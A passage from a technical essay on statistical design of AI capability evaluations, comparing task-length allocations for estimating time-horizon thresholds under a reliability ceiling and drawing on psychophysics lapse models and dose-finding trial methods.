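If the assumed model is right, a design chosen to discriminate between models is less efficient for estimation. The three-level allocation above is 24% as efficient for estimating the 50% threshold as placing every run at that threshold, while the D-optimal pair is 58% as efficient.

Atkinson's DT-optimality (2008) puts both aims into one criterion. Let E_D be an allocation's efficiency for estimating the assumed model's parameters, relative to the D-optimal allocation, and let E_T be its efficiency for discrimination, relative to the T-optimal one. DT-optimality maximises

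E_D^κ × E_T^(1−κ)

where κ is a weight between 0 and 1. Setting κ to 1 gives back D-optimality, and setting it to 0 gives T-optimality. For passes and failures, the Kullback–Leibler version takes the place of E_T.

Because the criterion is a product, a good result on one aim cannot make up for a zero on the other. A two-level allocation has no power to detect misfit, so E_T is zero, and so is the whole score for any κ below 1. The three-level allocation does better, with E_T at 100% and E_D at 59%.

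A crude compromise is to split the runs equally between the three-level and two-level allocations. For the same 90% ceiling, E_D is then about 82% and E_T about 74%. This mixture gives up about a quarter of the discriminating power and recovers more than half of the lost estimation efficiency. The DT-optimal allocation for equal weights must score at least as well.

The choice of κ depends on how seriously the evaluator doubts the curve and how harmful a wrong threshold would be, so theory does not supply it. The criterion also combines incompatible assumptions, because E_D is calculated as if the logistic model were right and E_T as if the rival were. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee a good threshold estimate when the rival is true.

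### Designs that limit the damage

An evaluator may care more about getting a roughly correct answer despite misspecification than about detecting it. The classic treatment of this problem, George Box and Norman Draper's *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design* (1959), splits the average squared error of a fitted curve over a region of interest into variance, which comes from noise, and squared bias, which comes from fitting the wrong kind of curve.

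If an experimenter fits a straight line between −1 and 1 but the true curve may be quadratic, putting half the runs at each end minimises variance. Bias is smallest when the runs have the same average, average square and average cube as points spread evenly over the region, which can be achieved by putting half the runs at −0.58 and half at 0.58. Box and Draper found that when variance and bias both contribute appreciably, the best design is close to the one that minimises bias alone.

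This result is surprising from the standpoint of Fisher information. It does not carry over exactly to a logistic threshold, but the system with a 90% ceiling showed the same pattern. Tasks of two and six hours gave a better estimate of its threshold than the wider D-optimal pair.

A design with two levels can limit the damage from a wrong model, but it cannot test whether the model fits. Box and Draper therefore also asked experimenters to choose, among designs with a small total error, one with a good chance of revealing that the model is inadequate.

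The conflict is sharpest for the design with the most power. In the three-level example, the best logistic fit has a 50% threshold of 2.2 hours, which is much further from the true 3.2 hours than the estimate from either pair. The error is large because the allocation is meant to make the logistic model fit as badly as possible. If the test rejects the model, the evaluator can fit a model with a ceiling to the same three levels and recover the right threshold. But with 100 runs the deviance test misses the ceiling about 41% of the time, and the evaluator would then probably report a threshold that the allocation has made less accurate.

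Douglas Wiens developed designs that guard against a range of departures from the assumed model, not just one known form. The experimenter specifies how far the truth might stray from the model, finds the departure that would do the most harm under each design, and chooses the design whose worst case is least harmful. Such designs often replace repeated runs at a single level with runs at several nearby levels. In an AI evaluation, the short tasks would take 40, 50 and 60 minutes instead of all taking 50, with almost no loss of precision.

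### The rival has to be named in advance

The obvious objection to T-optimality is that it is circular, because the design depends on the true curve, and an evaluator who knew that curve would not need to test for it. In practice evaluators have to guess the curve, so they may optimise the design to detect the wrong alternative.

Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) show in *Robust T-Optimal Discriminating Designs* how much a wrong guess about a parameter can reduce a design's efficiency. They consider two dose–response curves from biochemistry, one of which has an extra parameter for the response at zero dose. An experimenter who guesses −0.25 for that parameter when its true value is −1 gets a design that is less than 15% efficient over a wide range of values for another parameter. That design would need more than six times as many observations to match the best one.

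One option is a Bayesian design, which here maximises the remaining gap averaged over the rival's possible parameter values. For ceilings, this might mean spreading the probability between 80% and 99%. However, rivals that are far from the assumed model produce large gaps and dominate the average. An 80% ceiling would count for much more than a 98% one, even though it would be easy to notice anyway.

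The standardised maximin criterion avoids this by dividing the gap for each rival by the largest gap any design could achieve against it. It then maximises the smallest of these ratios. Dette, Melas and Shpilev regard the choice between the two approaches as a matter of taste, but find the Bayesian version more natural when some parameter values are clearly more likely than others. The maximin version seems safer when a subtle fault would matter and nobody can justify a set of probabilities, but it can use much of the budget on a rival that is very unlikely.

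Both replies also extend to rival models with different shapes. An evaluator could include a ceiling, an asymmetric curve and a jump between two sets of tasks, and give each a weight. Computation used to be the obstacle, because every possible parameter value adds another comparison. Atkinson and Fedorov's procedure can fail with more than five comparisons, but Dette, Melas and Guchenko's method handles more than 240. *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to extend the Bayesian approach to other error distributions.

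A designer can also leave the rival model partly unspecified. Dette, Guchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal discrimination designs for semi-parametric models*, specify only the rival's average response at each level and let the distribution around that average vary. This flexibility matters for measurements such as blood concentrations, but it adds nothing for a single pass-or-fail run, because the success rate fixes the whole distribution.

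The true curve may not be on the list of rivals, however long the list is. A three-level test has one degree of freedom, so it can detect only one pattern of gaps, and it can't detect a departure that occurs only between the tested levels. For ordinary linear regression with constant noise, Wiens showed in 1991 that spreading the runs evenly over the range maximises the lack-of-fit test's smallest power over all departures of a given average size. An even spread is rarely the best design for detecting any particular fault, but it doesn't require guessing correctly which fault is present. A reasonable compromise is to allocate tasks mainly to detect the faults that would matter most, and to keep a few at lengths that aren't needed to test any named rival.

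### When finitely many tests can certify a capability

Even a varied set of tasks leaves most possible tasks untested. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) examines when results on a finite set of tasks can support a claim about a whole family of tasks. It defines a capability as a summary of a system's performance over the entire family, such as its average or worst score. The answer depends on which summary the evaluator wants.

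Average scores are easier to estimate because they don't require a success curve. If an evaluator draws tasks at random from a fixed distribution, the sample's average score estimates the distribution's average, however the system works internally. Estimating a success rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 96 independently drawn tasks.

Trouble starts when the claim covers several distributions, or environments, at once. Wu and colleagues prove that with m environments and a permitted error of ε, the evaluator may need a number of tests proportional to m/ε², which is no better than testing each environment separately. Savings are possible only if the environments overlap. The evaluator then draws tasks from one shared distribution q and reweights each result by how much likelier that task is in environment i than under q. The cost depends on the χ²-radius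 V, which is small when some choice of q covers every environment well. Their protocol needs on the order of

(1 + V) log(m/δ) / ε²

tests, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound, although it requires a condition on how well the evaluator's tests cover the environments.

A 15-minute task is never also a four-hour task, so sets of tasks at five separate lengths do not overlap. For such environments, V equals m − 1 and the method saves nothing. Without a success curve, each length needs its own sample, or about 480 tasks for five lengths at the precision above. An evaluator who uses only 100 tasks relies on the assumption that success follows the curve to make up for the other 380.

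Claims about every task in a family are much harder. Suppose the tasks are all the strings of n binary digits and the evaluator wants to count the system's failures. Wu and colleagues compare a perfect system with one that fails only on a hidden block of consecutive strings. The chance that at least one of T tests lands in a block of W strings is at most about TW/2ⁿ. With 20 digits there are about a million tasks, and 2,500 tests will miss a block of 101 failures at least three quarters of the time. Choosing each test based on earlier results does not help, because every result is a pass until a test lands in the block.

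This affects simple systems too, because a very small logic circuit can check whether a number lies in a given block. The result holds even when the number of tests exceeds the size of the circuit. Wu and colleagues expect similar limits for neural networks but do not prove them.

An inability argument must meet the same demanding standard, except that the system must fail every task in a family rather than pass every one. A low average success rate therefore does not establish that the system cannot carry out any dangerous strategy.

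Evaluators can draw conclusions about untested tasks when some structure connects them to tested ones. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if an evaluator knows that a system computes some parity function, ten random tests will detect a wrong one with 99.9% probability. For thresholds, a success curve similarly connects tested and untested task lengths, but no theorem guarantees that an AI system follows the curve. Wu and colleagues advise evaluators to state the assumptions a certificate depends on, which for a threshold include the shape of the curve at every untested task length.

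## A worked comparison of five task allocations

This example compares five task allocations with the same budget on an invented system to show how precision, power and bias trade off. The figures are original calculations, not results from a real evaluation.

The evaluator has 240 runs, each on a different task. If the logistic model is right, the system has a 50% threshold of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6 per natural-log unit of task length. These values resemble those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gave that model a threshold of 12 hours at 50% and about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a slope close to 0.6. With a slope this shallow, a task must be about 5.3 times longer to be one logit harder.

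| Allocation | Levels in logits | Task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single | all 240 runs at 0 | 12 hours |
| 2. Pair | 120 each at −1.543 and 1.543 | 157 hours, 55 minutes |
| 3. Spread | 48 each at −3, −1.543, 0, 1.543 and 3 | 1,780 hours, 157 hours, 12 hours, 55 minutes, 5 minutes |
| 4. Stretched | 48 each at −3, −1.543, 0, 1.543 and 6 | as the spread, with 2 seconds in place of 5 minutes |
| 5. Easy-only | 48 each at 0.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 6 | 5.2 hours, 59 minutes, 5 minutes, 24 seconds, 2 seconds |

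The pair is the D-optimal allocation. With the single allocation, the evaluator cannot estimate the slope and has to assume it. The assumed value here, 0.6, happens to be correct.

Nobody could build all of these suites today. A 1,780-hour task would take a person most of a working year, and the suite METR used in early 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours. For a system this strong, the easy-only suite is the closest of the five to what evaluators have had. METR has since added tasks far longer than those in its original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

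### Precision if the logistic model is right

For the single allocation, each run gives 0.25 units of information, so 240 runs give 60. The standard error is 1/√60, or 0.129 logits, which becomes 0.215 on the logarithmic time scale after dividing by the slope. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 7.9 to 18.3 hours, a factor of e^(1.96 × 0.215) = 1.52 on either side of the estimate.

The factor is 1.74 for the pair and 1.81 for the spread, because both allocations move runs away from the threshold to estimate the slope.

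Stretching the spread raises the factor only from 1.81 to 1.86, because the runs that move were already contributing little information. A run at level 3 gives 0.045 units of information about the threshold, less than a fifth of what a run at level 0 gives, and a run at level 6 gives 0.002. An evaluator who trusts the logistic model therefore has no reason to replace the five-minute tasks with two-second ones, though doing so would lose almost no information.

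The easy-only suite is much worse, with a factor of 3.04. Most of its tasks are too easy to provide much information about the threshold, which lies beyond its longest task. The evaluator has to extend the curve past the data, so an error in the slope becomes an error in the threshold.

For comparison, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from a suite of similar size, extended a factor of 1.9 below the estimate and 2.3 above it. The invented evaluator gets slightly narrower intervals with the first four allocations, as expected for someone who knows where the threshold is and has independent tasks on both sides of it.

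### What a 90% ceiling does to each estimate

Now suppose that one run in ten fails whatever the task. The true success rate is 0.9σ(x), where x is the level in logits. It reaches 50% at x = log 1.25, or 0.22, so the true threshold is 8.3 hours instead of 12. The evaluator doesn't know about the ceiling and fits the plain logistic model. The results below use the expected number of passes at each level.

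| Allocation | Noncentrality | Power of a 5% test of fit | Estimated threshold | Estimate ÷ true threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0 | no test possible | 8.6 hours | 1.04 |
| Pair | 0 | no test possible | 6.7 hours | 0.81 |
| Spread | 1.2 | 13% | 6.0 hours | 0.73 |
| Stretched | 9.7 | 75% | 3.9 hours | 0.47 |
| Easy-only | 2.4 | 23% | 40 hours | 4.8 |

The single and the pair have too few levels for a test of fit, while the other three allocations leave three degrees of freedom.

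The spread allocation gains little from having five levels. On its five-minute tasks, the system succeeds 86% of the time, and the fitted curve predicts 89%. With 48 runs, the observed rate would vary by about five percentage points from chance alone, so a three-point gap is weak evidence against the curve. The spread allocation would need about 2,200 runs for 80% power, compared with about 270 for the stretched allocation.

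A test designed specifically to detect a ceiling has more power on the same results. Its power is about 29% for the spread, 46% for the easy-only suite and 93% for the stretched allocation.

The stretched allocation is so much more powerful because the system fails two-second tasks far more often than the plain logistic model predicts. With a slope of 0.6 and a threshold of 12 hours, the model predicts about one failure in 400, but the system fails about five of 48. These failures are very improbable under that curve, and the model can make them more probable only by flattening it, so the maximum likelihood estimate of the slope drops from 0.6 to 0.37.

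| Task length | 1,780 hours | 157 hours | 12 hours | 55 minutes | 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 4% | 16% | 45% | 74% | 90% |
| Fitted success rate | 9% | 20% | 40% | 63% | 96% |

A flatter curve predicts too many passes on the hardest tasks, so the fit shifts the whole curve towards shorter tasks. The estimated threshold falls to 3.9 hours, less than half the true value. The roughly five failures on trivial tasks therefore give the test most of its power, but they also cause most of the error in the estimate if the evaluator keeps the logistic model. Without the two-second tasks, the estimate would have been much better, but there would have been little sign that the model was wrong.

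The spread has the same problem in a milder form. The logistic model already predicts that the system will fail about 5% of the five-minute tasks, so extra failures there are less improbable under the model and lower the slope less, to 0.49.

The single allocation gets within 4% of the true threshold, but that accuracy depends partly on the evaluator having assumed the right slope. With the same results, an assumed slope of 0.3 would give an estimate 0.74 times the true threshold, and an assumed slope of 1.2 would give one 1.23 times the true threshold. The small error is therefore not enough reason to test only near the threshold. Inattention usually matters less, as *ASTEROID*, a paper on a tablet test of stereo vision, reports that the exact rate of wrong answers it causes, between 0.1% and 10%, does not usually affect threshold estimates.

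### Why the bias reverses without hard tasks

The easy-only suite has the same two-second tasks as the stretched allocation, and failures on them flatten the fitted curve in the same way, to a slope of 0.23. But the suite has no tasks beyond the threshold, so it lacks the many failures that would lower the curve at longer task lengths. The curve starts at a high success rate on short tasks and declines so slowly that it only reaches 50% at 40 hours, nearly five times the true threshold. METR gives the same explanation for why occasional failures on easy tasks raise its 50% thresholds for the strongest models.

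An attentive evaluator would notice that the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval, taken as every threshold that the results do not significantly contradict under the fitted model, runs from about 5 hours to more than 5,000. It contains the true value of 8.3 hours only because it is so wide. If more tasks of the same five lengths brought the total to 2,400 runs, the interval would narrow to about 18 to 108 hours, which excludes the true value.

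*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post about OpenAI's model, shows how much an estimate can depend on whether the suite includes hard tasks. The post examines tasks that the model must answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. The suite lacked long tasks, and the fitted threshold was 150 minutes. The post then adds ten hypothetical benchmarks with task lengths from 2 to 96 hours and assumes that the model would score zero on all of them. The estimate falls to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. The zeros are guesses, so the lower figure is hardly a measurement, and the post does not show that a ceiling caused the higher one. Still, the eightfold drop is a good indication that the short tasks did little to constrain the estimate.

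The direction of the error also depends on which threshold the evaluator reports. The invented system reaches 80% success on tasks of 22.5 minutes. The easy-only curve gives an 80% threshold of 6 minutes, about a quarter of the true value, but a 50% threshold that is nearly five times too high. For the single allocation, the assumed curve is almost exactly right at 50% but gives an 80% threshold of 51 minutes, more than twice the true value.

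### Fitting a ceiling or using nearby tasks

If the test rejects the logistic model, the evaluator can switch to the curve from the ceiling test, which adds the ceiling c as a third parameter. The 50% threshold then changes from h to the task length at which the fitted success rate, including the ceiling, equals one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) made a similar change at the other end of the curve, adding a floor for lucky guesses on multiple-choice benchmarks.

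The other remedy is to keep the logistic model but fit it only to runs on tasks near the threshold. In the spread and stretched allocations, these are the 144 runs on tasks of 55 minutes, 12 hours and 157 hours. In the easy-only suite, the nearest are the 96 runs on tasks of 59 minutes and 5.2 hours. The table shows the expected estimate as a multiple of the true threshold, followed by the factor by which the 95% interval extends in each direction.

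| Allocation | All tasks, no ceiling | Ceiling fitted | Nearby tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.73 | 1.00 (factor 2.3) | 0.88 (factor 2.0) |
| Stretched | 0.47 | 1.00 (factor 2.2) | 0.88 (factor 2.0) |
| Easy-only | 4.8 | 1.00 (factor 3.9) | 1.06 (factor 5.2) |

The stretched allocation is the worst of the first four when the model has no ceiling, but it estimates the threshold more precisely than the spread once the model includes one. Its two-second tasks measure the ceiling almost directly, with a standard error of 4 percentage points compared with 8 for the spread, so the other groups can determine the threshold and slope. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, similarly uses flashes far brighter than those used to find the threshold to determine the lapse rate within the same fit.

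This remedy does not work for the single or the pair, because there are three unknowns and the single gives only one success rate and the pair only two. An evaluator could instead assume a value for the ceiling, but that would add another assumption they could not check against the data.

An evaluator who uses only nearby tasks does not need to know what is wrong with the rest of the curve. The method leaves a small bias and discards 40% of the runs in the spread and stretched allocations and 60% in the easy-only suite. The evaluator must also decide which tasks count as nearby, and should do so before seeing how the choice changes the answer. For the easy-only suite, the method removes nearly all of the bias but leaves an interval from about a fifth to five times the estimate, and no choice of curve can make up for the missing hard tasks.

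Evaluators can infer a ceiling too quickly. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* does not treat errors on the easiest stimuli as proof of lapses, because those stimuli may not be easy enough. The study includes lapse parameters only when a formal model comparison warrants them. The spread allocation has this problem, because a five-minute task is not easy enough to distinguish a ceiling from a shallow slope. A two-second task can distinguish them, unless the true slope is far shallower than 0.6.

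### Claiming that a system is below a dangerous threshold

Suppose a developer has fixed a dangerous task length in advance and wants to show that the system's 50% threshold lies below it. The developer makes the claim if the fitted success rate at that length is significantly below 50%, using a one-sided test with a 2.5% error rate. Now take a system with a 90% ceiling whose true threshold is exactly at the dangerous length, so that the claim is false. If the developer keeps the plain logistic model, the chance of making the false claim is approximately:

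| Allocation | Single | Pair | Spread | Stretched | Easy-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false claim | 2% | 10% | 15% | 38% | below 0.1% |

If nobody acts on the test of fit, the stretched allocation here produces a false claim about 15 times as often as the developer intended. The rate falls if the developer withdraws the claim whenever the test rejects the model. The general test fails to detect the ceiling 25% of the time, and in large samples its result is roughly independent of the estimated threshold, so the chance of a false claim drops to about 10%. With a test aimed at a ceiling, it drops to about 3%, close to the intended rate. Withdrawing the claim barely helps the spread, where the general test still leaves the rate at about 13%, and it cannot help the pair at all.

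So a developer can use the stretched allocation safely only after committing to what happens if the test fails. This commitment matters more for a safety case than for a research paper, because a reader of the paper can refit the curve, while the safety case may include only the threshold.

The single allocation stays close to the intended error rate, but a reviewer cannot confirm this from the results. Staying close depends on tasks that happen to lie near the threshold and an assumed slope that happens to be right.

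With the easy-only suite, the developer will almost never make a false claim, but will rarely make a true one either. The dangerous length would have to be about 650 times the true threshold for the developer to have an even chance of clearing the system under the plain logistic model. Fitting a ceiling reduces this to about four times. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the same difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6. METR needs easy tasks that a model can solve and harder ones that it can't to bracket the model's abilities, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's interval for the model ran from 5 to 66 hours.

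A developer cannot count on the overestimate as a safety margin. It arises because the evaluation has no hard tasks, and adding them can turn it into an underestimate, as the stretched allocation shows. It also applies only to the 50% threshold. If the dangerous level is defined at 80% success, the easy-only curve gives an underestimate, which is the unsafe error.

If the developer knows the dangerous length in advance, it can avoid much of this by running tasks of that length. With 240 such tasks and a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is about six percentage points either way, and the estimate does not assume a success curve. However, this shows only whether the system passes half of those tasks. A system that completes a dangerous task one time in five would be well below the 50% threshold and could still do a great deal of harm.

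### Limits of the example

The comparison covers only one fault, and the stretched allocation suits that fault unusually well. If the system's success rate instead had a floor, because it passed some tasks by luck however hard they were, the two-second tasks would be of little use and the 1,780-hour tasks would matter most. The first four allocations would miss a dip in success confined to tasks between 55 minutes and 12 hours, because they have no tasks in that range. The figures are also large-sample approximations, and with only about five failures expected on the easiest tasks, the actual power could differ somewhat from 75%.

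Those few failures are also weak evidence because five two-second tasks with faulty scoring scripts would look just like a 90% ceiling. Repeated runs would help tell the two apart, because a broken task fails every time, while failures from a ceiling should fall on different tasks in different runs. METR mentions sensitivity to broken tasks as one reason it does not report thresholds at 99% success, along with the difficulty of designing very short tasks and timing humans on them.

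The calculation also treats the 240 tasks as independent, whereas METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families of similar tasks. If the invented suite consisted of families of three equally long tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a family, the variance of each group's success rate would be 1.6 times as large. The noncentrality for the stretched allocation would fall from 9.7 to about 6.1, and a test that allowed for the correlation would have power of about 52% instead of 75%.

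Finally, the example assumes that every task length is exact. METR estimates that 80% of its researchers' guesses at task length fall within a factor of four of the true value. At a slope of 0.6, an error of a factor of four moves a task by 0.83 logits, which changes the chance of success from 50% to 70% for a task at the threshold of a system without a ceiling. The same error barely changes the chance of success on a two-second task, so the group that reveals the ceiling also depends least on accurate labels.

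## Simulations and proofs from psychophysics and dose finding

Psychophysicists plot an observer's chance of detecting a stimulus against its physical strength, such as the contrast of a faint pattern on a screen. This gives a success curve with stimulus strength in place of task length. The threshold is typically the strength that the observer detects half the time. Statisticians who design early cancer trials use a similar curve, in which the chance of a toxic reaction rises with the dose of a drug. Both groups had practical reasons to keep most trials near one point on the curve, and both have studied what they lose by doing so.

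### Staircases and QUEST

In a staircase procedure, the experimenter makes the stimulus weaker after each detection and stronger after each miss. The strength soon hovers around the point where steps up and down are equally likely, which is the 50% detection threshold. If the experimenter waits for two detections in a row before weakening the stimulus, steps up and down are equally likely when p² = 1/2, where p is the probability of detection, so the strength hovers around the level detected about 71% of the time. A staircase assumes little except that stronger stimuli are easier to detect, but it sets each step using only the last one or two answers.

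QUEST, which Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published in 1983, estimates the threshold from all the answers so far. In methods of this type, as King-Smith (1994) describes them, the program finds the most likely threshold after each trial and presents the next stimulus at that strength. The most likely threshold after the last trial is the final estimate. QUEST treats the threshold as the only unknown, so the experimenter has to supply the slope and the rest of the curve's shape beforehand.

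By the end of a run, most trials lie close to the threshold, much as in the single allocation of the worked comparison. Kuss (2005) advises against fitting a whole curve to the trials from such a run, because the best placement for estimating one point is poor for estimating the rest of the curve.

### What lapses do to a fitted curve

Observers sometimes blink or press the wrong key, and so fail on a stimulus they could easily have seen. Psychophysicists call these errors lapses. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, write the chance of a correct answer as

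p = γ + (1 − γ − λ)·F(x)

where x is the strength of the stimulus, F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, γ is the chance of a lucky guess and λ is the lapse rate. The reliability ceiling is therefore 1 − λ. In their examples the observer chooses between two alternatives, so γ is 1/2.

They imagine an observer who gets 50 trials at each of six strengths. With one trial left, the observer has made no errors at the highest strength, and the best-fitting curve has a slope of 1.045. Then the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrongly, which lowers the success rate at that strength from 100% to 98%. If the fit assumes that lapses never happen, this one answer out of 300 nearly halves the slope, to 0.560, for the same reason that a few failures on two-second tasks flattened the curve in the worked comparison. If the fit also estimates λ, the slope is 1.062, which is almost unchanged.

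To see how much this matters in ordinary experiments, Wichmann and Hill simulated seven ways of placing the six strengths, with 120 to 960 trials in total and lapse rates from 0% to 5%. They repeated each combination 2,000 times. When the fit ignored lapses, errors were largest for the four schemes that included strengths where F exceeds 90%, with slopes up to 30% too low. Errors were smaller for the other three schemes, including one that clustered its trials around the threshold.

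Clustering did not remove the problem, though. With 480 trials and a lapse rate above 2%, the bias in the clustered scheme's threshold estimates exceeded a quarter of their standard deviation, a common limit for acceptable bias. Adding trials made the problem worse because it narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias. At 960 trials, the bias exceeded the limit in all seven schemes at almost every nonzero lapse rate, and the true value often lay outside the 95% interval.

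Part of this error comes from how Wichmann and Hill define the threshold. They remove lapses first and place the threshold where F equals 1/2. By that definition, the invented system with a 90% ceiling has a threshold of 12 hours instead of 8.3, so the single allocation's estimate of 8.6 hours is 3.4 hours too low rather than 0.3 hours too high. Removing lapses makes sense in psychophysics, because missing a stimulus during a blink is not evidence about the visual system. For an AI system, the right definition seems to depend on the use. For a customer who runs the system once, a crash is as bad as a lack of skill. An attacker can run it again after a crash, so the 12-hour figure is more relevant to a safety case.

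Wichmann and Hill reject leaving out easy stimuli as a way to avoid the bias, because nobody knows the curve well enough in advance to avoid high success rates, easy trials help to estimate the slope, and some bias remains without them. They recommend estimating λ together with the threshold and slope, with λ restricted to between 0% and 6%. They report that with 480 or more trials, this gave essentially unbiased estimates under every scheme. Fixing λ at a small value such as 2% worked only if the true lapse rate was within about one percentage point of it. The estimates of λ itself were poor, because an experiment contains so few lapses.

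Nicolaas Prins disputed the remedy in 2012. He repeated the simulations and found the same bias in fits that ignored lapses, but also a systematic bias in fits that estimated λ as recommended. His alternative includes trials at a strength so high that any error there must be a lapse. The two-second tasks serve the same purpose in the stretched allocation.

The 6% limit would not suit AI systems either. Wichmann and Hill regard a higher lapse rate as a sign that the observer needs encouragement or replacement, but an evaluator has to measure the system as it is. If a system's accuracy has a ceiling of 90%, its lapse rate is 10%, and the limit would stop the fit from reaching that value.

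Later adaptive methods can measure lapses during the run. Watson's *QUEST+* extends the original procedure to other unknowns, including the slope and the lapse rate. Prins's psi-marginal method (2013) estimates the lapse rate only as far as this improves the estimates of the threshold and slope. Very easy stimuli are therefore useful in both methods, though not in the original QUEST. However, both still choose trials by assuming that the true curve belongs to a particular family, so they give an experimenter no particular reason to look for a dip halfway along the curve.

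### Testing the fit by simulation

Psychophysicists rarely have more than about 50 trials at each stimulus strength, and often have far fewer. Wichmann and Hill show that with so few trials, the usual chi-squared cut-off for the deviance can be badly wrong. In one test they simulated two trials at each of 60 strengths. When the true success rates ran from 52% to 85%, the cut-off falsely rejected the curve in 31% of the data sets. When the rates ran from 72% to 99%, it missed 95% of the data sets that should have been rejected. With 240 strengths and the lower range of success rates, false rejections rose to 90%. A large total number of trials therefore doesn't make the cut-off reliable. This matters for AI suites because few of their tasks share the same length.

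Their alternative is to simulate the distribution of the deviance:

1. Fit the curve to the real data.
2. Use the fitted curve to generate 10,000 artificial data sets with the same strengths and numbers of trials.
3. Compute the deviance of each artificial data set.
4. Reject the curve if the real deviance is larger than nearly all the artificial ones.

In Wichmann and Hill's version, the experimenter does not refit the curve to each artificial data set. This makes the test lenient, because the curve was fitted to the real data but not to the artificial data. With five levels and two fitted parameters, a nominal 5% test would reject a correct curve only about 1% of the time in large samples, and it would also miss more wrong curves. Refitting the curve each time, which Wichmann and Hill mention as an option for comparing models, corrects this. Someone evaluating an AI would also have to simulate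 the differences between tasks, because the method as described treats every trial at a given level as independent.

An overall test can also miss a pattern in the errors. One of Wichmann's own data sets had 50 trials at each of ten stimulus strengths, and its deviance was almost exactly average for a correct curve. But the gaps between the data and the curve had a correlation of −0.61 with the predicted success rates, and only about 0.15% of the simulated data sets had a correlation that low. Wichmann and Hill therefore rejected the curve. In another data set the deviance looked acceptable, but the gaps rose steadily over the course of testing because the observer was improving with practice.

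They also drop each strength in turn and refit the curve. If an estimate moves outside its original 95% interval, they advise collecting more data near the dropped strength. In the stretched allocation, this check would flag the two-second tasks, because dropping them raises the fitted slope from 0.37 to about 0.54. An evaluator would at least learn which group of tasks the result depends on, even if the overall test had passed.

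### The continual reassessment method

A phase 1 cancer trial looks for the maximum tolerated dose. Among the handful of doses available, this is the one whose chance of serious toxicity is closest to a target, often 20%, 25% or 33%. John O'Quigley, Margaret Pepe and Lloyd Fisher proposed a way to find it in *Continual reassessment method* (1990). A simple version goes like this:

1. Before the trial, the statistician guesses the toxicity αᵢ of each dose i.
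2. The working curve gives dose i a toxicity of αᵢᵃ, where a is the only unknown. Setting a = 1 gives back the guesses, and a larger a lowers them all.
3. After each patient, the statistician estimates a again from all the results so far.
4. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to the target.

The trial's final answer is the dose that the next patient would have received. The logic is close to QUEST's, but the motive is ethical. In *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs*, O'Quigley and Conaway (2010) argue that the older designs give more patients than necessary a dose that is too toxic or, more often, too weak to help.

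They admit that the rest of the curve may be hard to estimate when most patients are treated at the same one or two dose levels. They don't consider this serious, because a dose-finding trial rarely aims to estimate the whole curve, and they expect the working curve to be right only near the target. The 1990 paper also treats the shape of the curve as of little interest.

### When a wrong curve still finds the right dose

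Shen and O'Quigley showed in 1996 that the method can settle on the right dose even if no value of a makes the working curve correct at every dose. *Design specification of Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Method based on consistency conditions* (2024) lists what their proof requires. The working curve must rise with dose and move in only one direction as a increases. The unknown a must lie in a finite interval, and a technical condition ensures that the likelihood has a single peak. True toxicity must also rise with dose and exactly equal the target at the best dose.

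For each dose i, some value aᵢ of the parameter a makes the working curve correct at that dose. If the curve is wrong, these values differ. The proof's remaining condition, the demanding one, is that the working curve still picks out the true best dose under every aᵢ. The estimate of a ends up between the smallest and largest aᵢ whatever doses the patients have received, so the statistician chooses the right dose. Later patients then all get that dose, and the working curve becomes exact there.

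Take three doses with guessed toxicities of 5%, 20% and 50%, and a target of 20%. Suppose the middle dose really does have a toxicity of 20%. The working curve picks the middle dose whenever a lies between about 0.76 and 1.62, which translates into these limits on the truth:

| | Low dose | Middle dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed toxicity | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| True toxicity that Shen and O'Quigley's condition allows | 0.8% to 10% | 20% | 33% to 59% |
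| True toxicity that the relaxed condition allows | below 10% | 20% | above 33% |

The last row uses a weaker condition that Cheung and Chappell proposed in 2002. It requires only that a curve matched to a dose that is too low points to a higher dose, and a curve matched to a dose that is too high points to a lower one. They conjectured that this was enough, and the conjecture was proved in 2012.

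Now suppose the high dose has a true toxicity of 30%, which breaks both conditions. If early patients happen to have no reactions, the trial may move up to the high dose. As results accumulate there, the working curve will predict 30% toxicity at the high dose and only 6% at the middle one. Since 30% is closer to the target than 6%, every later patient also gets the high dose. The curve fits the new data perfectly, so the results would not show that the middle dose was better.

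*Convergence of Nonparametric Long-Memory Phase I Designs* (2009) finds that the method converged in only a small fraction of simulated cases, and suggests that real drugs rarely meet Shen and O'Quigley's conditions. On this reading, their theorem covers only very mild errors in the curve, while Cheung and Chappell's version looks far more realistic. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) proposes a more modest goal, that the trial should eventually choose a dose whose toxicity is within a stated margin of the target. With a 20% target and a margin of six percentage points, any dose with toxicity from 14% to 26% would be acceptable, so the trial that got stuck at 30% would still fail.

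### Treating at the best dose conflicts with finding it

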